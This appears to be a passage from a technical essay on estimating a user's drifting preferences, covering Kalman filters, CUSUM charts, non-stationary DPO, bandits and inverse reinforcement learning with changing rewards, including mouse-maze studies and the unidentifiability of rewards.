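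This may explain part of a dispute among sociologists. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) contrasts findings from short panels with evidence from long ones, in which people's attitudes and values change after major life transitions. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues argue in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that researchers have disagreed because they asked whether people change instead of how much.

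The survey results support treating a long-standing user's sudden change in requests as temporary by default, because she is more likely to return to her usual preference than keep the new one. An assistant should hold this assumption less strongly if she is young or has just changed jobs, or if the new behavior tends to persist once it starts, as gun ownership does. If her next several requests under similar conditions also depart from the old pattern, noise becomes a poor explanation, though a long-lasting state such as a stressful month remains possible. Whether the assistant should then serve the new preference or the old one is partly a moral question, since she might not endorse the change herself.

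## How far back should an estimate look?

Some changes last, so even an assistant that treats sudden changes as temporary by default can't trust its old evidence about a user forever. If it averages only her last few evenings, a slip or a bad day can throw the estimate off. Averaging the last three years cancels out the slips, but much of that evidence may describe a preference she no longer has. How far back the assistant should look depends on how noisy her behavior is and how fast her preference changes.

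### Noise against staleness

Suppose the assistant gets one score a day for how much brevity the user wants. Each score is her current preference plus an error with variance s². For now, the error includes passing states as well as noise. Her preference follows a random walk, moving each day by a random step with mean zero and variance q. The assistant estimates today's preference by averaging the scores from the last W days.

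That average has two sources of error. The daily errors partly cancel, which leaves a variance of s²/W. The other source is staleness, because older scores don't reflect the steps the preference has taken since. Nearly every score in the window is missing the latest step, while only the oldest score is missing the earliest one. A step that is missing from a share x of the scores adds x²q to the error variance. The shares run evenly from about 0 to 1, so x² averages 1/3, and the W steps together add about qW/3:

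error variance ≈ s²/W + qW/3

The first term shrinks as the window grows and the second term rises. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, at

W = √(3s²/q)

We can measure everything in units of s, so that s = 1. If the typical daily step is .05, then q is .0025 and the best window is √1200, or about 35 days. The typical error is then about .24. The brevity scores had an s² of 6, so one unit is about 2.4 points and the estimate would typically be off by 0.6 points. The preference itself would typically move 2.3 points in a year.

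The Spearman-Brown formula assumes a stable trait, so it implies that observing more occasions always improves the estimate. Here the improvement stops after five weeks, and a plain average can't do better than .24 however long the assistant has known the user.

The window doesn't have to be exactly right. Making it twice or half the best length raises the typical error by only 12%. Since W depends on the square root of q, an assistant that misjudges q by a factor of four also raises the error by only 12%. Misjudging q by a factor of 100 would more than double the error.

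The steps of a random walk often cancel one another, so a preference that moved .05 in the same direction every day would make old evidence outdated much faster. The average would lag behind the current preference by about half the window, the best window would be only 9 days, and the typical error would be .40.

### Letting old evidence fade

A 35-day window gives full weight to a score from 34 days ago and none to a score from 36 days ago. The Kalman filter reduces the weight gradually instead. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, use it as the starting point for a model of how people and animals learn. The filter stores an estimate m and the variance of its uncertainty, w. When a new score y arrives, it computes

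α = (w + q) / (w + q + s²)

new m = m + α(y − m)

new w = (1 − α)(w + q)

The learning rate α is the share of the surprise, y − m, that the filter adds to its estimate. A faster drift raises α, because the old estimate is more likely to be out of date. Noisier scores lower α, because each score is less informative. If the steps and errors follow bell curves and the filter has the right variances, no other method has a smaller average squared error.

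The learning rate depends only on the ratios between the variances, as *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* points out. The starting uncertainty determines the first learning rate, and the drift determines the long-run rate. For a new user, the assistant might start from the average user's score, with an uncertainty equal to the variance between people (4/6, or .67, for the brevity scores). Its estimate would then move 40% of the way toward her first score, about 10% toward her tenth, and eventually just under 5% toward each new one.

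At that long-run rate, a score loses half its weight every 14 days, and the typical error is .22, only slightly better than the plain average's .24. So choosing the right timescale matters much more than the exact shape of the weights. The table shows what happens when q is ten times larger or smaller.

| Typical daily step | Typical movement in a year | Best window | Error of the window | Half-life in the Kalman filter | Error of the filter |
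|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .158 | 3.0 | 11 days | .41 | 4 days | .38 |
| .05 | .96 | 35 days | .24 | 14 days | .22 |
| .016 | .30 | 110 days | .13 | 44 days | .13 |

The filter also handles gaps better. If the user stays away for 60 days, a 35-day window is empty when she returns. The filter still has its old estimate, but its uncertainty has grown by q for each day of absence, so her first new score moves the estimate 17% of the way toward that score instead of 5%. Someone who uses the assistant once a week needs a longer window, about 13 scores over three months, and even then the typical error is nearly .4.

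A learning rate that never falls to zero is also useful in inverse reinforcement learning. In *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, Krishnamurthy and Yin (2021) use a constant step size to track a reward that changes abruptly.

### Thirty messages that count as ten

So far the errors on different days have been independent, but a stressful week affects several days in a row. Suppose the errors on neighboring days correlate at f, and that the correlation falls to f² after two days, f³ after three, and so on. Then n observations carry about as much information about the average as

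n(1 − f)/(1 + f)

independent ones. Thirty daily messages with f = .5 count as only 10. In the window calculation, this triples the effective noise variance, so the best window grows from 35 days to 60 and the typical error from .24 to .32.

Messages from the same evening overlap even more, because they share one state and the correlation between their errors doesn't fade from the first message to the last. If any two errors correlate at ρ, n messages are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. The brevity scores had a state variance of 3 and a noise variance of 3, so ρ is .5. Ten messages from one evening therefore count as 1.8 independent messages, and a thousand would count as less than 2. If the state accounted for 90% of the error variance, ten messages would count as 1.1.

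An assistant that treated those ten messages as independent would therefore be far too confident. With ρ = .5, its standard error would be too small by a factor of about 2.3.

### When a preference jumps

The random walk describes gradual change well, but a new job can shift a preference overnight. The Kalman filter with a 14-day half-life would still be off by half the shift after two weeks and by a tenth after six and a half. Raising the learning rate would correct the error faster but make the estimate noisier when nothing has changed. The alternative is to keep the slow estimate and run a separate test for sudden shifts.

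Factories have long used such tests to notice when a machine goes out of adjustment. One of them, the CUSUM chart, keeps a running sum of deviations from the usual level. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the rule for upward shifts as

new C = max(0, C + y − k)

where y is the latest deviation in standard deviations and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart signals a change when C exceeds a threshold h. A second sum does the same for downward shifts. A single odd score soon fades from the sum, while a run of moderately high scores builds up. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, notes that setting k to half the shift one wants to catch gives the shortest delay for a given rate of false alarms.

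The table below shows the average number of observations before an alarm when k = .5 and h = 5. The last column is for a simpler rule that raises an alarm only when a single score is more than three standard deviations from the usual level.

| Size of the shift, in standard deviations | CUSUM | Single-score rule |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 44 |
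| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

A one-standard-deviation shift would be about 2.4 points on the brevity scale, and the chart would take about ten days to detect it. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 would add about two days to that delay and make false alarms a little over a third as frequent.

At one false alarm per user every 465 days, an assistant with a million daily users would have more than 2,000 false alarms a day. If a user's preference really jumps once every five years, about four out of five alarms will be false. An assistant that discarded its old evidence at every alarm would usually discard evidence that was still valid.

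These delays also rest on favorable assumptions. *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024) describes software for such calculations that assumes independent, normally distributed data. Correlated errors make false alarms more frequent, since a tiring fortnight produces the kind of run that sets off an alarm. The calculation also treats the usual level as known, whereas an assistant has only an estimate of it. Gradual drift will eventually set off the alarm as well. An alarm after ten days can't show whether the new level will last, since the French students' temporary shift during lockdown could have triggered one too.

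### Discounting old comparisons

Engineers who train language models on human preferences have the same problem on a larger scale, because their datasets may combine comparisons collected over several years. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes et al., 2025) proposes non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO).

Ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, using the model itself in place of a separate reward model. An answer's reward depends on how much more probable training has made it. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the choice the person made, so training makes the recorded choices more probable, giving old choices the same weight as new ones.

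NS-DPO starts from a Dynamic Bradley-Terry model, which keeps the usual formula but lets the rewards change over time. To learn the rewards at the present time T, Son and colleagues multiply the loss for a comparison made at time t by γ^(T−t−1), where γ lies between 0 and 1. (This γ discounts past evidence, not future rewards as in reinforcement learning.) With γ = .95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 steps, the same half-life as in the Kalman example.

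For a simplified type of model, they prove a guarantee when

γ = 1 − √(B/(dT))

Here d is the number of parameters, T is the number of time steps, and B is an upper limit on how far the parameters move in total. The paper's synthetic test has d = 8 and T = 100, and the parameters move along a quarter circle about 3.14 long. The formula gives a γ of about .94 and a half-life of 11 steps. The choice of γ hardly mattered in practice, since accuracy stayed above 80% for any value from .5 to .97.

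The half-life from this formula is less sensitive to drift than the Kalman filter's. If a preference moves a quarter as far each day, the filter's half-life becomes about four times as long, but the formula's only doubles. The filter assumes random steps that partly cancel, whereas the guarantee covers any pattern of movement within the limit B, including one sudden jump. That protection slows learning. The guaranteed loss falls with the number of comparisons n as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many at the usual n^(−1/2) rate for fixed rewards.

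Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on the 7-billion-parameter open language model Llama 2, using three kinds of simulated drift over 100 time steps. In the first, survey answers moved gradually from those typical of the United States to those typical of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences with more than 60% accuracy, compared with around 55% for methods that ignore time. In the second, one reward model labeled the earlier comparisons and another labeled the later ones. In the third, the basis for preferences moved from a helpfulness score to a safety score. After sudden switches, NS-DPO outperformed methods that ignore time by up to 20 percentage points. When preferences stayed the same, it did as well as ordinary DPO.

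These results show that discounting works when a large part of the old data is wrong. They are weak evidence about people, because the researchers created the sudden switches by swapping one automatic scorer for another. In the test with two reward models, NS-DPO and DPO performed about equally when the switch reversed 70% or fewer of the comparisons, and few users will reverse 70% of their preferences. For the sudden switches from helpfulness to safety, the researchers also calculated γ from the date of the switch, which an assistant wouldn't know.

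### Forgetting while choosing

NS-DPO learns from a finished dataset, but an assistant gets feedback only on the answers it gives. If it always gives short answers, it may never learn that the user has come to prefer long ones. Researchers study this as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks one option and learns only that option's reward. The algorithm's regret is the total reward it loses by not always picking the best option.

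Bandit algorithms for changing rewards mostly use the methods already described: sliding windows, discounting of old observations, and periodic restarts. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) gives a sliding window's regret over T rounds as growing like √(V·T·log T), where V is the amount of change. That is the usual rate when V counts sudden switches. For drift of total size V, Omar Besbes, Yonatan Gur and Assaf Zeevi showed in 2014 that the best achievable regret grows roughly as V^(1/3)·T^(2/3). If preferences keep changing at a constant pace, V grows in proportion to T, and under either rate the average regret per round never falls to zero. The error in the window calculation likewise stayed at .24.

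Sampling some options at random helps an algorithm notice a change. *PREFER* (2026) tests this with two versions of a system that summarizes product reviews and learns which aspects of a product a reader cares about. Only one version selects evidence partly at random. When a simulated reader's interest moved gradually from one aspect to another, both versions lagged behind, but the partly random one shifted its estimate toward the new aspect and recovered better than the other.

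Windows and discounts also forget every preference at the same rate. A user who starts to prefer detailed answers probably still wants accurate ones, and an assistant shouldn't have to relearn that. When PEARL, the algorithm of Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, makes a prediction for a user that is worse than its recent average for her, it becomes less certain only about the features of the answer it just gave. They tested it on ratings that 1,500 people gave to answers from 21 language models, with simulated changes in preference, and it beat sliding windows and discounting by 3 to 10 points out of 100.

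The principle is sound, but the test may not show how well it works for someone whose preferences change only partly, because a change in the paper's analysis reverses all of a user's ratings, so that her favorite answer becomes her least favorite. PEARL also reacts within a single interaction, and the CUSUM figures suggest that reacting this quickly causes false alarms. It raises its uncertainty on about 40% of interactions, and many of those increases must be responses to noise.

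The differences are smaller in real histories. *LATTE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a person's past Amazon reviews to predict what they would write next, and measured how closely the generated text overlapped with the real review. The score was .176 with no personal history, .219 with an average of all the person's past reviews, .223 with an average of the last eight, and .231 with an average that gave older reviews exponentially less weight. Using personal history at all therefore improved the score much more than weighting it by age did.

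Their own method, which scored .259, first subtracts what similar customers wrote about the same product, removing much of the effect of the situation. It then uses a small neural network to forecast the person's next review. After the same subtraction, a plain average of the person's whole history scored .240, a blend of that average with the latest review scored .235, and the latest review alone scored .222. Simply favoring recent behavior can therefore make predictions worse, although a model that learns patterns in the order of the reviews can improve them. Most of these customers had fewer than 20 usable reviews, so noise may often have been a bigger problem than outdated reviews.

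### Where does the drift rate come from?

The best window depends on q, which the assistant has to estimate from the same noisy behavior. In the example, the best window is five weeks, but five weeks of scores reveal almost nothing about q. Suppose the assistant splits the 35 days in half and compares the two averages. They would differ by about .34 from noise alone if the preference were fixed, and by about .38 if it drifted with a typical daily step of .05, so one user's scores can't distinguish the two cases.

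Drift and noise both make scores more variable, but Piray and Daw explain how to separate them in principle. Drift makes neighboring scores more alike, because each day's preference starts from the previous day's, while noise makes them less alike. Their model uses this difference to estimate both quantities at once. In their simulations, the drift variance ranged from one sixth to one and a half times the noise variance. In the brevity example, it is only 1/400 of the noise variance, so drift barely affects how alike neighboring scores are. A passing state that lasts several days also makes neighboring scores more alike, so it could easily inflate the model's estimate of drift.

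Confusing noise and drift pushes the learning rate in the wrong direction. In Piray and Daw's simulations, learners that could not detect noise treated random variation as change and adjusted too quickly, while learners that could not detect drift treated change as noise and adjusted too slowly. *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* describes a simpler filter that updates its estimate of the drift after every observation, based on how far the preference seems to have just moved. Piray and Daw note that such models treat the amount of noise as known, which makes them prone to mistaking noise for drift.

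An assistant could also try several values of q and keep the one that best predicts the user's next score. This takes many scores, because the noise in each one hides most of the difference between values of q. In the example, using a q that is ten times too large or too small raises the typical error in the estimated preference from .22 to .29, but raises the average squared prediction error by less than 4%, which would take hundreds of daily scores to notice. A full year of them would determine q only to within a factor of about four in either direction. An error of that size makes the estimated preference only slightly less accurate, but few users would want to wait a year for a well-tuned assistant.

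Data from other people can help us estimate sooner how fast preferences drift. Comparing the two halves of a 35-day record for 500 users would clearly show whether their preferences drift at .05 a day on average, provided that long-lasting moods don't distort the comparison. Panel studies can also provide a starting estimate. If the trait behind the brevity scores loses 2% of its correlation each year, as Conley estimated for personality, the typical change over a year is 0.4 points on the ten-point scale. The formula then gives a best window of about 200 days. Tastes in answer length could easily change faster than personality, so 200 days is probably closer to an upper limit than a recommendation.

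An average rate will still be wrong for many people, and probably too slow for the youngest adults. The same user may also need different windows at different times, such as a long one during years in the same job and a much shorter one in the months after she leaves it.

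## Can inverse reinforcement learning recover a reward that changes?

A Kalman filter or a sliding window can track a single number, such as how much brevity a user wants. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has to recover a whole reward function from sequences of actions. If the reward can also change during observation, too many reward functions fit the data, so the observer has to assume some limit on how the reward changes.

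### A reward that fits anything

Suppose an observer knows exactly how likely a person is to take each action a in each situation s at each time t. Write this probability as π_t(a|s). Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, start from a result that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch published in 2021. If the person chooses in the nearly optimal way that IRL usually assumes, then every reward function of this form explains her behavior perfectly:

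r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a|s) + ν_t(s) − γ E[ν_{t+1}(s′)]

Here s′ is the next situation, γ is the discount factor, and ν can be any function of time and situation that is zero after the last step.

The simplest choice is to set ν to zero everywhere, so that the reward for an action is the logarithm of its probability. If the evening user asks for a short answer with probability .73, short answers get a reward of −0.31 and long ones −1.31. The difference is 1, as in the Bradley-Terry model. If her probabilities reverse tomorrow, the rewards reverse too. Rewards defined this way fit whatever she does, so they can't predict what she will do. Setting ν to zero also implies that she never plans ahead, because every future situation is worth zero to her. Other choices of ν fit her behavior equally well but imply that she does plan ahead.

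In a grid of 25 squares with five actions and 50 time steps, the observer can learn 6,250 choice probabilities, but there are 6,250 unknown rewards and 1,250 unknown values of ν. This leaves 1,250 degrees of freedom, however much data the observer collects.

A fixed reward is ambiguous too. As Shehab and colleagues point out, someone who walks from A to B may like B or dislike A. But behavior can contradict the assumption that the reward is fixed. For example, no fixed reward explains a user who mostly picks short answers one year and long ones the next in otherwise identical situations. Methods that let the reward change need some limit on how it can change, so that behavior can contradict their assumptions too.

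### Smooth change

In *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) assume that rewards drift gradually. They tested the idea on recordings that Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues had made of mice in a dark maze with 127 junctions and dead ends. Ten mice were thirsty and could drink at one dead end, and ten others were not thirsty. Both groups could move freely between a home cage and the maze for seven hours.

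Their method, dynamic IRL, builds the reward from a few "goal maps". Each map gives every location s a fixed value u_k(s), and the reward at time t is a weighted sum of the maps:

r_t(s) = α_{1,t} u_1(s) + … + α_{K,t} u_K(s)

Only the weights α change, and each follows a random walk with small steps, like the drifting preference in the Kalman filter example. Over 20 time steps in this maze, describing the reward with two maps takes 294 numbers, compared with 2,540 if the reward can vary freely at every location and step.

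The method starts with random maps and weights, then adjusts them in turn. First it holds the weights fixed and adjusts the maps to make the recorded choices more probable, with a penalty for extreme values. Then it holds the maps fixed and adjusts the weights, with a penalty for large jumps. It repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. The researchers chose the number of maps, the discount factor and the size of the random steps that best predicted trips left out of the fitting.

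Dynamic IRL was fitted to 160 of the thirsty mice's trips, with another 40 held out. Two reward maps were enough, one with a high value at the water port and the other at home. The weight on the water map started high and fell, and after about six seconds home became the more rewarding place. The other mice had an "explore" map in place of the water map. In both groups, dynamic IRL predicted the held-out trips much better than methods with a fixed reward.

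It is less clear that any individual mouse's reward changed smoothly. The model uses one time course for all the trips, so its weights describe an average. If every mouse lost interest in water suddenly, but at a time that varied between trips from the second to the tenth second, the proportion of trips still heading for water would decline steadily over those eight seconds. A weight shared across trips would follow that decline.

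Ashwood and colleagues attribute the change to satiation and fatigue, but the mouse's reward might not have changed. The port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had good reason to leave even if it was still thirsty.

Dynamic IRL also needs more than a hundred trips that unfold similarly. The researchers found them with a clustering algorithm, which also excluded roughly the first 25 trips of each mouse, when it was still learning the maze. An assistant might find a hundred similar evenings in a user's logs and learn how her wishes change between the first question and the last. It can't learn how they drift over ten years this way, because she lives through those years only once.

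### Switching between a few rewards

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe et al., 2023) assumes that an animal has a few fixed reward functions and switches abruptly between them. The observer can't see which one is active. In the paper's method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, the chance of switching depends only on the current reward function. A reward function with a 95% chance of staying active at each step lasts 20 steps on average.

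The method begins with guesses about the rewards and the switching probabilities. It uses them to compute how likely each regime was at each step, given the choices before and after. If a turn toward the water has a probability of .9 under a "thirsty" reward and .1 under a "tired" one, and both regimes seemed equally likely beforehand, that step gets a weight of .9 for the thirsty reward. The method then re-estimates each reward from the weighted steps, updates the switching probabilities, and repeats.

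A model with more regimes nearly always fits its training data better, so Zhu and colleagues compared models with the Bayesian information criterion, which subtracts a penalty for every extra parameter. The model with two regimes scored best on the maze data. For the thirsty mice, one regime led to the water port and the other led home, and a mouse that had turned for home rarely went back to looking for water.

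Their method predicted held-out trips better than dynamic IRL did, and they conclude that abrupt switching describes natural decisions better than smooth change. But the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between abrupt and smooth change. In a simulated test, their method did better even when both methods used a single fixed reward, probably because it solves for the reward more exactly. The simulated agents were also designed to switch abruptly.

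In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced SWIRL, a model in which the chance of switching rewards depends on where the animal is, and the reward for a location can depend on where the animal has just been. These additions let them use 238 recordings of 500 steps each, whereas earlier work had used selected trips of about 20 steps.

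The second addition lets the reward depend on the mouse's last location. In SWIRL's "explore" regime, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward was 0.7 for arriving at the water port from elsewhere, 0.4 for staying there, and 1.0 for leaving. A single reward function can therefore explain why a mouse leaves the empty port after drinking, without any change in the reward function itself.

The Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model (PRISM) uses a small neural network to estimate the current regime from everything the animal has done so far in a recording. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, report an average log-likelihood of −0.65 per held-out choice with three regimes, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of .52 and .48 for the move the mouse actually made, where guessing among four moves would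 give .25. Their results by number of regimes are as follows:

| Regimes | Log-likelihood per held-out choice | Typical probability of the actual move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | .42 |
| 2 | −0.76 | .47 |
| 3 | −0.65 | .52 |
| 4 | −0.59 | .56 |
| 5 | −0.55 | .58 |
| 6 | −0.52 | .59 |

These scores probably overstate how well PRISM predicts. At each step, its network estimates the regime from both the animal's location and the move the animal is making. If the researchers scored the held-out choices the same way, as their description implies, the regime estimate already contained information about the move being predicted. With four regimes that each favor a different one of the four moves, the network could match the regime to the move and score almost perfectly without predicting anything. In the maze, a penalty on rapid switching limits this problem. Sheng and colleagues used no such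 penalty for their recordings of people steering a robot arm, where the score rose without leveling off, from −1.81 with two regimes to −0.82 with six.

The data therefore don't determine how many regimes there are. SWIRL's held-out fit leveled off at four, but Ke and colleagues report three because the fourth only split "explore" into two similar maps. Sheng and colleagues also chose three for the maze, and four for the robot arm, because further regimes produced segments too short to interpret. When Zhu and colleagues studied nine mice choosing between two water spouts, their criterion allowed two or three regimes, and they chose three partly on biological grounds. These decisions are reasonable, but when an observer says that a user "has three modes", the number usually depends on how finely the observer chose to divide her behavior.

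Researchers can check inferred rewards against data the method never used. Ke and colleagues did this by recording dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, in mice wandering an empty arena. Across five regimes, the correlation between inferred reward and dopamine ranged from .04 to .48. The dopamine data give some support to the inferred rewards in two regimes and almost none in at least one.

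### Fewest switches

Shehab and colleagues look for the reward that explains the behavior while changing as few times as possible. They don't fix the number of regimes in advance.

Their algorithm starts at the last time step and extends an interval backward for as long as one constant reward can explain every choice probability in it. It then marks a switch and starts a new interval with a new reward. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of switches in polynomial time. A reward that explains an interval also explains any part of it, so making each interval as long as possible never requires an extra switch.

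The guarantee concerns the simplest explanation, and the truth may be more complicated. It also assumes that the observer knows the choice probabilities exactly. With a limited number of observations, the algorithm accepts any reward that fits within a margin of error. The researchers tested it on simulated agents in a 25-square grid whose rewards changed five times in 50 steps:

| Recorded runs of 50 steps | Switches found, on average |
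|---|---|
| Exact probabilities known | 5.0 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 400,000 | 2.0 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 |

At one run per evening, 200,000 runs would take nearly 550 years. The test was harder than learning whether someone likes short answers, because every combination of square and action had its own random reward and the test required 99.99% confidence. But in easier problems, too, the method would report too few changes when it had little data. An assistant that used it would treat a user's preferences as stable until there was strong evidence that they had changed.

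The same paper also tries requiring all the rewards to be mixtures of as few underlying maps as possible. Unlike dynamic IRL, this version makes no assumption about how the weights change over time. The researchers learned rewards in an open grid and used them to predict behavior in a copy with barriers. This version's log-likelihood was −1.252, close to the −1.250 for the true reward and better than the −1.324 for a fixed reward and −1.355 for dynamic IRL. Predicting behavior in a changed environment is a stricter test than predicting more behavior in the old one, because a reward that only summarizes old habits will often predict poorly when the environment changes.

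### When the person is still learning

A person's behavior can also change while her reward stays the same, because she is still learning how to get what she wants. Giles and Chan show that observing such a learner can reveal more about preferences than observing an expert.

In their example, one button usually gives an apple and the other usually gives a banana, but with probability ε the machine gives the other fruit. Suppose an expert knows how the machine works, and the fruit she likes is worth 1 to her and the other −1. She picks the better button 83% of the time when ε is .1, 60% when it is .4, and 50% when it is .5. At .5 the buttons are equivalent, so we can't tell from her choices which fruit she likes.

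A learner knows nothing about the machine, so her first press is random. If the button gives her a fruit she likes, she presses it again with probability .73, and if it gives her the other fruit, with probability .27. When she gets a banana and presses the same button again, the observer has evidence of about 2.7 to one that she likes bananas, whatever the value of ε. At ε = .4, even two choices by the expert, who faces the same decision each time, provide evidence of at most 2.2 to one. To learn this much from the learner, the observer has to see which fruit came out.

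In simulations on a small grid, learners revealed more about the reward than experts did when choices were noisy, and less when choices were nearly optimal.

An observer who mistakes a learner for an expert infers the reward poorly. The grid had 25 possible reward functions, so the true one started with a probability of 4%. After 181 runs by a learner, an observer who assumed a fixed policy had barely raised that probability. Observers who allowed for learning did much better, even with some details wrong. For one kind of learner, they gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% across most of the incorrect settings that Giles and Chan tried. The fixed-policy observer did worst on the earliest runs, so it makes sense to let people practice before recording their choices. The same problem arises in an assistant's first conversations with a new user, who is still discovering what the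 assistant can do.

Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, infer an agent's rewards from how its behavior changes as it learns. If an agent becomes much more likely to repeat an action after trying it, the result was probably rewarding. To estimate the agent's policy at each stage, they group neighboring runs, and the best group size depends on the same trade-off as the best observation window. They assume the observer knows how fast the agent learns, which is realistic for some software but not for people.

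Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, apply a similar idea to records of liver transplants in the United States from 1995 to 2020 to study how the priorities for choosing recipients changed. When an organ arrives, their model scores each patient with a weighted sum of eight features, such as age and whether the patient is on dialysis. Patients with higher scores are more likely to be chosen. In the model, the true effect of each feature stays fixed, while the decision-maker's beliefs about it change with experience.

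One version of the method assumes that beliefs change by Bayes's rule, which restricts how they can move. The other assumes only that they change smoothly, as a random walk. The second version is mathematically very close to dynamic IRL with no planning, and calling the moving weights "beliefs" doesn't show that they are beliefs. If the weight on age fell over the years, the choices alone wouldn't show whether doctors had learned that older patients do better than expected or had come to care more about treating them fairly.

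### How much of this concerns people?

The transplant records are the only human data here that cover more than a short task, and they come from a national system in which doctors, rules and patients all changed. The robot-arm recordings also come from people, but each covers only a brief movement, such as grasping and carrying an object. The evidence for the minimal-switch algorithm and for learning demonstrators comes only from simulations.

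Most of the remaining evidence comes from mice, largely the same ones. Dynamic IRL, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, SWIRL and PRISM all rely on data from the ten thirsty mice in Rosenberg's maze. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025), which recovers changing rewards from the weights on recurring pieces of behavior, also uses mouse data, along with simulations. None of these studies followed individual people's choices over months.

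The changes that the methods found are also temporary, rather than the lasting kind that would count as drift. A mouse that wants water at the start of a trip and home at the end will want water again later. The methods have picked out passing states like thirst within seconds or minutes. The held-out trips came from the same recordings as the rest, so predicting them well doesn't test whether an inferred reward would still hold a month later.

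### One sequence, three explanations

Good predictions don't necessarily identify what changed. In an invented example, a mouse makes six trips in a two-armed maze, with water on the left and food on the right. It goes left three times, then right three times. The observer sees only these turns.

*A reward switch.* For the first three trips, water is worth 3 to the mouse and food 1. Then the values swap.

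A mouse that learns but has a fixed reward always values food at 3 and water at 1. It starts out convinced that the food is on the left and the water on the right, and it gives up this belief after three disappointments.

In this example, the observer doesn't see whether the mouse is thirsty. Food is always worth 3. Water is worth 5 when the mouse is thirsty and 1 when it isn't, and three drinks quench its thirst.

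In all three cases, the left arm looks better by 2 on the first three trips and worse by 2 on the last three. With logistic choice, the mouse takes the better-looking arm with probability .88 each time, so the sequence has a probability of .88⁶, or about .47. A mouse with no preference would produce it with probability 1/64. The observer therefore has evidence of about 30 to one that something changed, but no evidence about what changed, because the sequence is equally likely in all three cases.

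Further trips to the right would not help much, since all three accounts predict them for as long as the mouse isn't thirsty. Different observations would:

| Observation | Reward switch | Learner | Thirst |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the mouse does in the left arm on early trips | Drinks eagerly | Shows little interest in the water | Drinks eagerly |
| First trips of a similar mouse that has seen both arms beforehand | Left | Right | Left |
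| The same mouse after a night without water | Right | Right | Left, then right |

The first two observations identify the learner, and the third separates thirst from a reward switch. All three require the observer to record more than turns or to change the conditions. Varying the conditions helps with ambiguous rewards in general. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes a 2022 proof that data from environments with sufficiently different dynamics are enough to recover a reward that carries over to new environments, even if the data don't fully identify the reward.

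The third account also shows that whether the reward changed depends partly on how the observer describes the situation. The mouse has one fixed reward if the observer counts thirst as part of the situation, but a reward that changes several times a day if the observer leaves thirst out.

Suppose the evening user asks for three short answers and then three long ones. Her taste may have changed. She may always have wanted to understand her spreadsheets and learned that short answers weren't enough. Or she may have had a deadline that has now passed. The assistant could look at what she did with the short answers, since follow-up questions and failed attempts would be evidence of learning. It could ask about the deadline, or wait for the next one and see whether she returns to short requests. Even then, it would be assuming that her requests follow her preferences rather than a systematic bias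 in how she chooses.

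## What stays hidden however long one watches?

Suppose the evening user picks the short answer on 73 of 100 similar evenings. Her true rate could easily be a few points higher or lower, since the standard error is about 4 points. After 10,000 evenings, the standard error would fall to about 0.4 points. More data reduces this uncertainty, but even an exact rate of 73% wouldn't show whether she likes short answers or keeps choosing them against her own interests.

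As in the two-armed maze, an observer can remove some ambiguity by changing the conditions. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) calls this kind experimental ambiguity and contrasts it with the harmless kind that arises because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change behavior. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that two sufficiently different environments are typically enough to determine a fixed reward up to a constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that selects each new environment by how much it should reveal, and that needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods.

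These results assume that the person chooses nearly optimally, with a known amount of noise. Villin and colleagues show that their guarantee weakens in proportion to how far she falls short of this assumption.

### Wants and mistakes together

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and contains all her biases. The observer sees only the resulting behavior. Every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces exactly that behavior, even if the planner has to ignore the reward and always do what she does. So an observer who knew what she would do in every possible situation still couldn't rule out any reward function.

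The evening user's 73% fits at least four explanations:

| How she chooses | Value of a short answer to her, minus a long one | Chance she picks short |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks what she prefers | +1 | .73 |
| Usually picks what she likes less | −1 | .73 |
| By habit, whatever the answers are worth | 0 | .73 |
| Overrates the effort of reading a long answer by 2 | −1 | .73 |

An assistant that wants to serve her should give short answers in the first case and long ones in the second and fourth.

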